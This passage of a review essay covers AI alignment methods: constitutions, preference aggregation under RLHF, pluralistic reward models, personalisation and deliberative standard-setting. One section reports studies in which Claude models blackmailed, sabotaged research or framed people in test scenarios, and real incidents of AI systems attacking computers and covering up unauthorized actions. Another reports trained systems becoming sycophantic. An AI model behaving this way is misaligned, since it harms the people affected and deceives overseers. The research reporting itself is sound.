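Suppose a school rule says students may not use AI for homework, and a student uses AI to quiz herself. If half the raters think the rule permits this, its ambiguity in this case is 1. If nine in ten do, it is 0.36, and if they all agree, it is 0. The rule's score is the average over many cases. Dong and colleagues also used language models as raters, and the resulting scores tracked human disagreement about university speech policies, the only area where they made this comparison. Asking a model to judge a rule's ambiguity directly worked badly when the researchers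 wrote rules that sounded decisive but divided the raters.

One reason to keep some flexibility in a rule's wording is that the rule may have to cover situations its drafters didn't foresee. A weaker reason is that vague wording can help people agree. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* points out that legislators can each assume the meaning they prefer, but Dong and colleagues looked for this effect in two large public discussions and found that more ambiguous statements did not attract broader support.

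More rules can't remove every doubt, since rules of interpretation need interpreting too, as the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart observed. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) takes up this point and recommends supplementing the principles with human decisions on a wide range of cases, much as court rulings show what a statute means in practice. For the baker, a principle about honest feedback could come with decisions on a hopeless plan, a risky but promising one, and one she has already signed a lease for. These decisions bring human judgement back into the method in a form people can inspect and dispute.

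### Does training on principles carry over to new situations?

No set of examples can cover everything an assistant will meet, so the value of a constitution depends on what the system does in situations its training left out. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this at Anthropic using fictional tests in which an AI agent can reach its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved:

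| Extra training | Amount (million tokens) | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI behaves well | 30 | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour in near-copies of the tests helped surprisingly little until the answers also explained the AI's choices. In the advice conversations, a person faced the dilemma and the AI took no action, yet training on them worked as well as training on the largest set of near-copies and used less than a twenty-eighth of the data. The advice conversations also led to the least misbehaviour in a broader automated audit. Training on near-copies can therefore make a system look safer than it is. Anthropic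 had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone. Their results fit this conclusion but don't fully separate the effect of teaching reasons from the effect of better answers in general. As the last step in preparing the advice conversations, Claude rewrote each reply to match the constitution more closely. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%, barely below its starting level.

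The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI characters who behave well. Training on a large enough set of these texts reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Such documents may help by clarifying what later examples are meant to teach. An assistant trained on examples of criticising weak business plans might learn to be honest or to discourage financial risk, since the examples fit both. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification before giving them examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which specification they had learned first.

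Others at Anthropic are less optimistic. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also describes real incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked computer systems or tried to cover up unauthorized actions.

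These accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues report controlled experiments, but mainly on two older models and a limited set of tests, while Lindsey's overall judgement includes newer systems. The experiments also include examples of narrow learning. In the research sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers about values depending on whether the researchers asked what it thought or what Claude thought.

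## Whose preferences count when people disagree?

A clear principle such as "give honest feedback" leaves open how blunt the feedback should be, and people disagree about that. When developers fit one score to everyone's comparisons, the fitting procedure acts as a voting rule that settles the disagreement, even though the developers never decided how to settle it.

### How one score becomes a vote

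Suppose raters compare three replies to the baker. A is blunt, B makes the same points gently, and C is a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B. Of the raters, 60% rank them A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Each row shows how often a reply wins.

| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (blunt) | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| B (gentle) | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 |
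| C (clumsier version of B) | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 |

Sixty percent of raters prefer A to B, and 60% prefer A to C. Everyone prefers B to C, so B has a higher average win rate than A, and a Bradley–Terry fit gives B the highest score. With C's score set to 0, A scores 1.24 and B scores 1.55. The reward model therefore predicts that 42% of raters prefer A to B, when 60% do. If the reference policy gives A and B equally often, the best policy at a KL penalty weight of 0.1 gives B about 21 times as often as A.

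Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that fitting a Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their average chance of beating a random rival, given unlimited comparisons and a score for each answer that can be set independently. This is the *Borda rule*. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking players in tournaments.

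The proof is short. Let P(y, z) be the share of raters who prefer y to z, and let Q(y, z) be the share that the fitted scores predict. A small increase in the score of y changes the loss in proportion to

average over rivals z of [Q(y, z) − P(y, z)].

At the lowest loss, this is zero for every answer, so each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the answers in the same order as their actual average win rates.

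The Borda rule favours answers that many people find acceptable. This can be reasonable when, as in the example, 40% of raters put the blunt reply last and nobody puts the gentle one last. Critics object that the rule rewards blandness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that it can also pass over an option that beats every other one head-to-head, as A does here.

A routine step in data preparation can reverse the result. Before fitting, many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair of answers and treat the minority votes as noise. Halpern and colleagues explain that the fitted model then ranks answers by how many of these pairwise votes they win. A wins two, B one and C none, so the blunt reply now ranks first, even though the raters and the formula are the same.

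Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences, a known weakness of the Borda rule. If A's supporters falsely rank C above B, B's average falls to 0.40 and C's rises to 0.50, so A wins with 0.60.

### When near-duplicates decide the result

If the developer deletes C, A wins by 60 to 40, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B. C had helped B only because B beat it easily. This matters for language models because they often write the same answer in many wordings, and how many of those wordings raters see depends on how the developer sampled them.

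The problem can arise even when raters see no difference between the duplicates. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to a vague reply D, and 75% prefer B to D. A's average win rate is 0.60 and B's is 0.575. Now add a paraphrase of D that raters like as much as D. A's average stays at 0.60, but B's rises above it to 0.63 because B's wins over D are now counted twice.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proposes giving less weight to answers with close neighbours. An answer's weight is the share of the space of possible answers that lies nearer to it than to any other answer in the data. The two versions of D then count about half each, which returns B's average to 0.575. The paper proves that adding a near-duplicate barely changes the scores under this method. In a test on one prompt, with language models as raters, duplicates changed the standard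 scores significantly more than the weighted ones.

The proof assumes that raters split almost evenly between near-duplicates, so it doesn't cover the first example, where everyone notices that C is clumsier than B. If A has half the weight and B and C a quarter each, B still scores higher than A, 0.575 to 0.55 (counting each answer as tied with itself). Developers also need a measure of similarity that reflects meaning, because a reply that recommends opening the shop and one that recommends not opening it may differ by one word.

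### Can a reward model overrule everyone?

If every rater prefers one answer to another, the Borda rule always ranks the preferred answer higher. A real reward model can fail to do so because it calculates every score with the same parameters, so changing one score changes others.

Suppose a reward model can score a reply only by multiplying its length by a weight. Raters usually prefer longer replies because they cover more, but everyone prefers one short reply to a padded version of it. Training makes the weight positive, so the padded version scores higher.

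No choice of weight would get every comparison right in that example. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024), as described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), gives a more troubling case. The reward model adds up weighted features, and some set of weights agrees with every unanimous preference and every majority, but minimising the loss selects different weights, which rank a unanimous pair in the wrong order. The two answers in that pair have almost identical features, so ranking them correctly reduces the loss less than fitting the other comparisons does. The result holds for Bradley–Terry and a broad class of other losses.

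More flexible formulas don't necessarily help. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Hollender and Kraiczy) extends the result to polynomial reward functions of limited degree. It also finds that sufficiently balanced comparisons restore unanimity, but the scores can still contradict a majority.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* measures how far the scores would have to depart from the formula to match these preferences. If three answers have feature values of 0, 1 and 2, no weight on that feature can put the middle answer first. With a weight of 1, adding 1.001 points to the middle answer's score puts it first. Such corrections can't be used on new answers, so the researchers also looked for weights that needed few of them. On real preference data, these weights produced 16.12% fewer violations than ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting, so most of the violations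 remained.

All these proofs concern fixed features or simple formulas, whereas large reward models usually adjust their features during training. The proofs show that a model with a low loss can still violate unanimity, but they don't show how often current systems do so.

### What does it cost to ignore how strongly people care?

Comparisons show little about how strongly a person prefers one answer to another, and combining comparisons from many people makes the problem worse. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth −1 point to 80% of users and 50 points to the other 20%. Its average value is 9.2 points, but users reject it in four out of five comparisons, so training teaches the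 chatbot to leave it out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always use such comparisons to rank options correctly by average benefit, even with unlimited data. This doesn't mean that a system should always serve whoever cares most, and they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much benefit can be lost. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer, and assume that each person chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in utility multiplied by a consistency factor s. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, but it isn't the penalty weight.) A method's *distortion* is

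best achievable average utility / average utility that the method achieves,

in the worst case. A distortion of 5 means that people could get as little as a fifth of the possible benefit. If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(s) = (s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)).

For large s, the lowest possible worst-case distortion is about s/2. The Borda rule, which RLHF follows when it has no KL penalty, has a distortion of at most D(s)². For large s, its worst-case distortion is at least about s, twice the lowest possible.

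| Consistency s | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for the Borda rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 5.0 | 25 |

Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose s is 10 and 9% of people value one answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 91% value that answer at 0 and all the others at 0.02. The minority nearly always choose their answer, and the majority reject it only slightly more often than they choose it, because they hardly care. Every pair of answers therefore splits raters 50–50. The minority's answer brings about five times as much average benefit as any other, but it can't be identified from the comparisons.

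A KL penalty can make RLHF much worse, with distortion that grows exponentially in s. Gölz and colleagues construct a case where raters mostly compare answers a and b with a third answer, c, which the reference policy almost never gives. The scores of a and b then depend mainly on how often raters prefer each to c. Because the KL penalty keeps c rare, training has to choose between a and b, using scores that are a poor guide to whether people prefer a or b.

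Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reply in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the answers raters compare and those the reference policy gives. They find that without this mismatch, the distortion of a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards grows only in proportion to s, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. Developers can therefore avoid the worst losses by collecting comparisons of answers from the model they are about to train. This won't help the 9% in the example, since their preferences are missing from the comparisons.

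### Asking each person twice

Suppose half the raters choose the blunt reply and half the gentle one. The raters may not care which they get, or they may form two groups with strong, opposite preferences. One comparison per person isn't enough to tell which is true. If each person also compares a blunt and a gentle reply to a different business plan, indifferent raters will choose the same style twice about half the time, while those with strong preferences will nearly always do so.

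Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person reveal how many people hold each type of preference. Developers can then choose what to optimise. For example, one answer might give everyone 2 points, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but a developer who wants to avoid leaving anyone badly off can choose the first.

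The extra question adds little work, but developers have to record which answers came from the same person and use them together. Gölz and colleagues show that even when each person makes several comparisons, RLHF still can't guarantee a distortion below D(s), because it treats that person's comparisons as if they came from different people. The proofs also depend on assumptions about how preferences relate to an answer's features. Response times can provide further evidence of how strongly people feel.

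### Nash learning from human feedback

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. If three equal groups rank three replies A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No single ranking of the replies agrees with the majority on every pair.

Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy without giving answers scores. It imagines two policies that each write a reply, with raters choosing between the replies, and looks for the policy with the best worst-case chance of winning:

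π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′).

The name comes from the Nash equilibrium of this game, in which neither policy can do better by changing. In the circular example, the solution gives each reply a third of the time. In the example with the clumsy paraphrase, it always gives A, which beats both other replies.

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the lowest distortion any method can guarantee, D(s), whatever the reference policy and whichever pairs people compare. Let U(π) be the average utility of a policy and let g = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) − 1/2. For any two policies,

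P(π beats π′) − 1/2 ≤ (s/4) × U(π) − g × U(π′).

The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every rival, including the policy π′ with the highest average utility, so the left side is at least zero. U(π′)/U(π) is therefore at most s/(4g), which equals D(s). With a KL penalty, the guarantee is relative to the best policy that stays equally close to the reference policy.

In practice, developers approximate the solution by training a policy against versions of itself, which is more complicated than fitting a score. Nash learning ignores exact duplicates but can still react to near-duplicates. Its guarantee concerns only the average, so it gives no special protection to minorities. For example, always choosing A leaves 40% of bakers with the reply they like least. The proof is a good argument for Nash learning where raters' preferences conflict in complicated ways, but it doesn't show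 that users of a trained chatbot would notice the difference.

### Sets of reward models

Another approach is to preserve the disagreement. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train several reward models, each with a weight, so that their verdicts match the spread of opinion. If 60% of people prefer A to B, then reward models with 60% of the total weight should prefer A to B. The measure of error is

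average over pairs of (share of reward models preferring the answer − share of people preferring it)².

In the example with the clumsy paraphrase, two reward models are enough to match people's preferences with zero error. One ranks the replies A, B, C and has a weight of 0.6, and the other ranks them B, C, A and has a weight of 0.4. A single ranking that follows the majority has an error of 0.16 on each of the two pairs people disagree about.

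The method needs data that show how raters split, which developers often discard when they keep only the majority verdict. The researchers used four public datasets:

| Dataset | Pairs of answers | Average raters per pair | Average share choosing the majority's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| PersonalLLM (scores from models instead of people) | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
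| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% |

Finding a perfect set of reward models is computationally intractable in general, but some set with a number of models proportional to 1/ε provably has an error of at most ε. In practice, the researchers add one model at a time and train each on the disagreement that the earlier ones don't capture. With models of 8 billion parameters, two to four reward models matched the raters' split better than any single ranking could. The improvement tapered off at around six.

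That comparison treats a single reward model's output as a yes-or-no answer for each pair. A Bradley–Terry model can also predict a 60–40 split, though training a policy on its scores can still make the policy produce the majority's preferred response almost every time. The small number of raters also makes the split hard to measure. If people split 60–40, the share among four raters typically misses the true figure by about 24 percentage points.

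A developer can train a policy on each reward model and then show the user several answers, let her choose a policy, or pick one at random in proportion to the weights. This requires training and storing several policies, some of which may represent views that most people would reject. The researchers show that removing the most extreme reward models need not make the match much worse, but a developer still has to decide which ones are too extreme. For sensitive questions, they suggest that a neutral answer may be better than one that reflects the spread of opinion.

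### Modelling differences that the data hide

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a cheaper method for data that don't record who disagreed. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The probability that a rater prefers a to b is then

Φ([μ(a) − μ(b)] / √[σ(a)² + σ(b)²]),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x. A wide range indicates that something missing from the data, such as the rater's income or instructions, affects the judgement.

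A developer can use the range of scores for each reply to avoid contested answers. Suppose one reply's scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and another's have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The first reply has the higher mean, but its 1st percentile is about −2.7, while the second's is about 0.5. A developer who ranks replies by their 1st percentile would therefore choose the second.

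The researchers tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the reward model which was which. They then gave it pairs of answers to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. These are the results for a version that divides the range into a fixed set of possible scores:

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picked the more helpful answer to a harmless prompt |
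|---|---|---|
| Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, without caution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, using the lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a range helped only when the range was used cautiously, and that caution lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 2 percentage points. The conflict in this test was between two sets of instructions, so the test is only indirect evidence about groups of people with different values. Caution also gives a small group something close to a veto. That may be right for dangerous instructions, but an assistant that avoided every contested answer could say little about politics or religion.

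### Does everyone need a personal reward?

If six out of ten bakers want blunt criticism and four want gentle criticism, the obvious solution is to give each baker the kind she wants. Few people provide enough comparisons to train a reward model for them alone, so most methods also use data from other users. *PRISM-X* tested one such method with people who had rated chatbots about two years earlier for the PRISM dataset. It links 68,371 ratings to profiles of 1,500 people in 75 countries, although it overrepresents white, Western and English-speaking people.

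The method adapts DPO. It learns a set of components that all users share and a personal mixture of them for each user. The mixture becomes ten artificial tokens that the system reads before the user's request. The training loss is

α × (loss using the personal tokens) + (1 − α) × (loss using generic tokens),

so the system also learns common preferences, which it can apply to new users.

In blind tests, 530 people compared this system with three others based on Llama models: an unmodified model, one trained with ordinary DPO on everyone's ratings together, and one given a written description of the user.

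| System | Chosen after the first reply | Rating compared with the unmodified model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Training on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Unmodified model | 22.0% | – |
| Written description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from training on a varied group of people. Personalisation added about 1.5 points, and after longer conversations people were not significantly more likely to rank the personalised system first. The written descriptions used 17 to 58 times as many tokens and gave worse results, largely because the systems using them wrote shorter answers. This is good evidence about real users, but it comes mostly from an 8-billion-parameter model and old ratings, so newer assistants with more data about each user might gain more from personalisation.

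The main objection to a personal reward is that it can entrench a person's biases. If the baker likes praise, pooling her ratings with other people's may dilute that preference, but a personal reward model learns it directly. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can also narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe.

*PRISM-X* partly supports this concern. The two systems trained on ratings scored 0.50 points higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale than the other two, and 0.63 points higher for trying to form a relationship with the user. People gave higher ratings to conversations with more of either trait, even after the researchers adjusted for length. But one of these systems was trained on everyone's ratings, so pooling them didn't prevent sycophancy. Because the figures combine both systems, they don't show whether personalisation made it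 worse.

A developer could personalise only some features, such as tone and detail, and keep the same standard of accuracy for everyone. The baker could then choose gentle criticism but would still learn that her shop can't pay its rent. Users also care how a system learns about them. On a 100-point scale of acceptability, participants rated methods that ask for their preferences at 74 on average, and methods that infer them from sources such as chat history at 53.

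Personalisation works best when the answer affects only the user. If a baker asks for accounts that hide a debt from her bank, even a perfect model of her preferences leaves out the bank's preferences, and the bank never rated any replies.

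## Should roles, institutions and public deliberation set the standard instead?

A human accountant would refuse to hide the baker's debt from the bank, however much the baker wanted it hidden, because accountants have duties to lenders and the law as well as to clients. Some critics conclude that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems too, and that the standard should come from the job a system does and from agreement among the people it affects.

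Researchers seldom defend their choice of preferences as a target. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences instead. The sample favours this result because it includes only papers that cite four well-known works on learning from human feedback.

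### The case against preferences as a target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons, which a record of preferences leaves out. Suppose two bakers both choose a gentle reply about their rent over a blunt one. One finds harsh criticism hard to take in, while the other would rather not hear about the rent at all. If the assistant later notices an unpaid tax bill, the first baker wants to be told gently and the second doesn't want to be told.

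More comparisons would tell the two bakers apart, as a defender of preferences can answer, so the argument mainly shows that knowing people's reasons helps a system generalise from limited data. But no number of comparisons can show whether the second baker's wish is a good reason to keep quiet about the tax bill.

The next argument is that some values don't fit on one scale, such as political freedom and material security. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap, and they cite experiments that found such gaps in people. An extra $100 a year in salary would settle the baker's choice between her own shop and a salaried job if she valued the two exactly equally, but not if she has a preferential gap between them.

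The best reply is that she has to choose eventually, and a reward function can record her choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people willingly trade quality against price. But in a career decision, an assistant that maximised a single score might steer her towards one option before she had made up her mind. An assistant could instead give each option a range of values and, where the ranges overlap, explain the considerations and let her choose.

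Some decision theorists regard preferential gaps as irrational because they seem to leave a person open to a *money pump*. Suppose the baker swaps her shop for the job, since she ranks neither above the other. She then swaps the job for her old shop at $100 more in rent, since she doesn't rank those two either. She is now strictly worse off than when she started.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer with a rule from work by Thornley and Petersen that an agent should never accept an option worse than one it has already turned down. The baker gave up the shop at the lower rent, so she refuses it at the higher rent. She keeps her preferential gap and avoids the loss. Johan Gustafsson, who developed the most extensive money-pump argument, relies on the principle that a rational choice depends only on the options still ahead, which excludes this rule. The dispute is therefore about whether a rational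 agent may consider what it has given up, and there is no obvious reason why it shouldn't.

This matters for combining preferences as well. In 1955 John Harsanyi proved a theorem that supporters use to defend adding them up. Suppose that every person and the AI system maximise expected utility, that people share the same beliefs, and that the system prefers whatever everyone prefers. The system's utility must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities:

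U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ.

If rational people can have preferential gaps, the theorem's first assumption is false and this conclusion no longer follows. A designer might still add up preferences, but would need another argument for doing so.

### Can informed preferences repair the target?

A common fix is to serve the preferences a person would have if she knew the facts and had thought them through. This corrects many judgement errors. For example, the baker wouldn't choose the flattering reply if she knew that her shop would lose money every month. Economists have proposed similar fixes, such as ignoring choices made under addiction or "laundering" preferences to remove the effects of bias.

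Edelman and colleagues object that each repair relies on judgements that preferences can't supply, such as what counts as full information and which conditions disqualify a choice. This objection is weaker than it looks, because standards based on roles also need outside judgements, such as what a good adviser does.

Other cases are harder to repair. If running a shop makes the baker care less about money and more about her neighbourhood, her new preferences may be no better informed than her old ones, so the repair doesn't determine which to serve. It also doesn't help with the hidden debt, because she would still want to hide it after careful thought. A defender could add the bank's informed preferences to hers, but would then have to decide how much each should count.

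### Standards that fit the role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that RLHF already uses something like role-based standards. Labellers usually judge whether a reply is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than whether they would enjoy it, so their choices are evidence about a standard for assistants.

The proposed standard for a general-purpose assistant is what a good assistant would do. Such an assistant would admit when it is unsure what the user wants, and leave hard choices to her. It would respect the values behind her requests and let those values develop without manipulating them. It would also respect other people, so it would refuse to deceive the bank.

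A system with a narrower role would have a narrower standard, such as the rules of the road for a self-driving car. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate these standards, an approach they call *contractualist*. For example, most users might enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted stories. Adding up their preferences would favour allowing such stories, but a negotiated standard could give copyright holders a veto.

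People may never agree on shared standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that agreeing on a few rules is easier than agreeing on one ranking of every outcome for everybody. Each group can also run its own system where that system hardly affects outsiders. For other cases, they suggest using standards that people would hypothetically agree to. This has the same weakness as informed preferences, because a designer has to guess what people would accept under conditions the designer chose. A real discussion removes some of the guesswork.

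### What is a thick model of value?

Philosophers call concepts such as honesty and cruelty "thick" because people use them to describe an action as well as to judge it, whereas a thin concept such as "better" is used only to judge. Edelman and colleagues propose *thick models of value*, which record what people care about in a structured form that includes reasons and social context.

They argue that preference scores mix values with impulses, addictions and social pressure. Someone who puts her career before her relationships produces the same data whether she is ambitious or under pressure. Institutions then simplify the data further. A user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement figure for the recommender system, a count of daily users for the company and quarterly revenue for the market.

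Written principles keep more of the meaning but can be interpreted in too many ways. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to "be helpful" could support giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the concepts. Free text also allows slogans. The words "Abolish the Police" alone don't show whether someone is expressing loyalty to a political side or a considered view about community safety.

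A thick model restricts what can count as a value or norm without specifying which ones are right, much as grammar restricts how people form sentences but not what they use them to say. Edelman and colleagues describe several possible restrictions. A model might count something as a value only if people regard it as part of living well, which would exclude getting rich as a means to something else. It might require that a community actually follows a norm, or that the norm helps people with different interests live together. It might also require a new value to correct an omission in an old one.

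For the baker's request, an entry in such a model might contain:

- **Context:** someone is about to risk her savings.
- **What to attend to:** losses she can still avoid, and wording that helps her take in bad news.
- **Reason:** she can't make her own decision without knowing the risks.
- **Improves on:** "be encouraging", which left out what happens to her afterwards.

The best reply is that ordinary text can express all of this. A long constitution can give reasons and worked cases, and the entry above is itself text that a language model would have to interpret. But the required format makes omissions easier to spot, since a missing reason leaves a blank. It is an open question whether the format also makes systems behave more consistently. Edelman and colleagues call the approach "still mostly theoretical", and their main worked example is the moral graph, which several of them had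 developed earlier.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked members of the American public to help write a constitution. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited a sample of 1,002 adults that matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. The participants voted on statements about how an AI system should behave and added statements of their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and 275 remained after they removed duplicates and unsuitable entries.

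Software then sorted the participants into two groups by voting pattern. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other, and two statements each have 87% support overall. If both groups support the first statement equally, it scores 0.87 × 0.87 = 0.76. If 96% of the larger group and 69% of the smaller group support the second, it scores 0.66. The effective cut-off was 0.723, so only the first would have entered the constitution. The researchers set the cut-off to give 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.

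*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. Multiplying the shares gives some protection to a group that votes differently, but only if the software detects that group. A small minority spread across both groups would barely affect either share. The public constitution can still include that minority's concerns if others support them, as it did with a principle about adapting to people with disabilities.

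The researchers trained two models that differed only in whether they used Anthropic's constitution or the public's. The constitutions shared about half their concepts, but the public's emphasized objectivity and accessibility more. The models performed almost equally well in language and mathematics, and people who used them found little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. On a test of social stereotypes, the model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine categories.

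When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence and the other model declined to answer. The public model also matched Americans' political opinions 2 to 3 percentage points less well, probably because it more often declined to give political opinions. This fits the public's written request for an impartial assistant.

The training was otherwise identical, so the comparison is good evidence that changing the constitution changed the model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the model does what the public asked, because Huang and colleagues did not directly measure how closely it followed the principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet investigated how closely such a model follows any specific principle.

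### Moral graphs

Some of the public's statements give little guidance, such as "The AI should be fun." In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to collect more specific values from 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three difficult requests to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asked what she should do.

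GPT-4 interviewed the participants about what they would pay attention to when answering, then summarised each person's value on a card. Someone might begin with a religious or political slogan and end up with a card about helping the girl find people with more life experience. The interviews produced a card for 97% of participants.

GPT-4 also wrote stories in which a person moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether that person had become wiser. If most thought so, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second and labelled it with the context. The resulting *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 arrows.

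They ranked the values with PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. A value scores highly if arrows lead to it from other values that score highly. If many people judge A wiser than B, and some judge D wiser than A, D gains some of A's support. In one example, a value contributed by someone who had considered an abortion rose in this ranking as more people took part, but fell slightly in a simple vote count. This shows how the method can give weight to relevant experience without naming experts in advance, though one example can't establish how reliably it does so.

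About 89% of participants thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value didn't come out as the wisest. That is encouraging, but participants typically spent only 15 minutes on the process and rated the graph without seeing a system trained on it, so their ratings resemble the immediate feedback that proved unreliable in the shopping experiments. GPT-4 also had a large influence on the result, because it wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Agreement with a persuasive story is weaker evidence than agreement with a neutral description. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method is susceptible to the model's biases.

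### The Habermas Machine

AI can also help a group write a statement together. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), they tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. Groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

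Each participant first wrote an opinion in private. One language model drafted many group statements, another predicted how each participant would rank them, and a simulated election used those predictions to select the best. Participants then ranked the selected statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to write new versions, and participants voted again.

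In 75 groups, the researchers compared the machine's first statements with those of a participant they had trained as a mediator and offered a bonus for success. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators weren't professionals. The machine's statements were somewhat longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer, but not significantly fairer as summaries of the group's opinions.

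Discussion through the machine also brought people's views closer together. Agreement, measured as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue, grew by about eight percentage points. It didn't change in separate groups who only read and rated one another's opinions, so exposure to other views is unlikely to explain the shift.

The machine's statements gave minority views at least proportional weight. On average, 29% of a group held the minority view, which had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in those written after the criticisms. Even with this extra weight, the minority gained supporters less often than the majority did, in 20% to 26% of discussions compared with 29% to 32%.

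The researchers repeated the process with a representative sample of 200 people over three weekly sessions. The share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change. The sessions left out the expert testimony and fact-finding that citizens' assemblies normally include. The machine doesn't check facts either, so its statements may repeat a group's false beliefs.

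These discussions were about British public policy. They show that people can agree on a text with a machine's help, but not that the text would be a good standard for an AI system. The machine also selects statements by predicting people's preferences, so errors in those predictions could affect the standard before any training begins.

*Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues accept that private mediation may lose some benefits of meeting in person, such as the chance to build relationships. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes relatively little empirical work on how well language models support deliberation.

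### Who runs the process?

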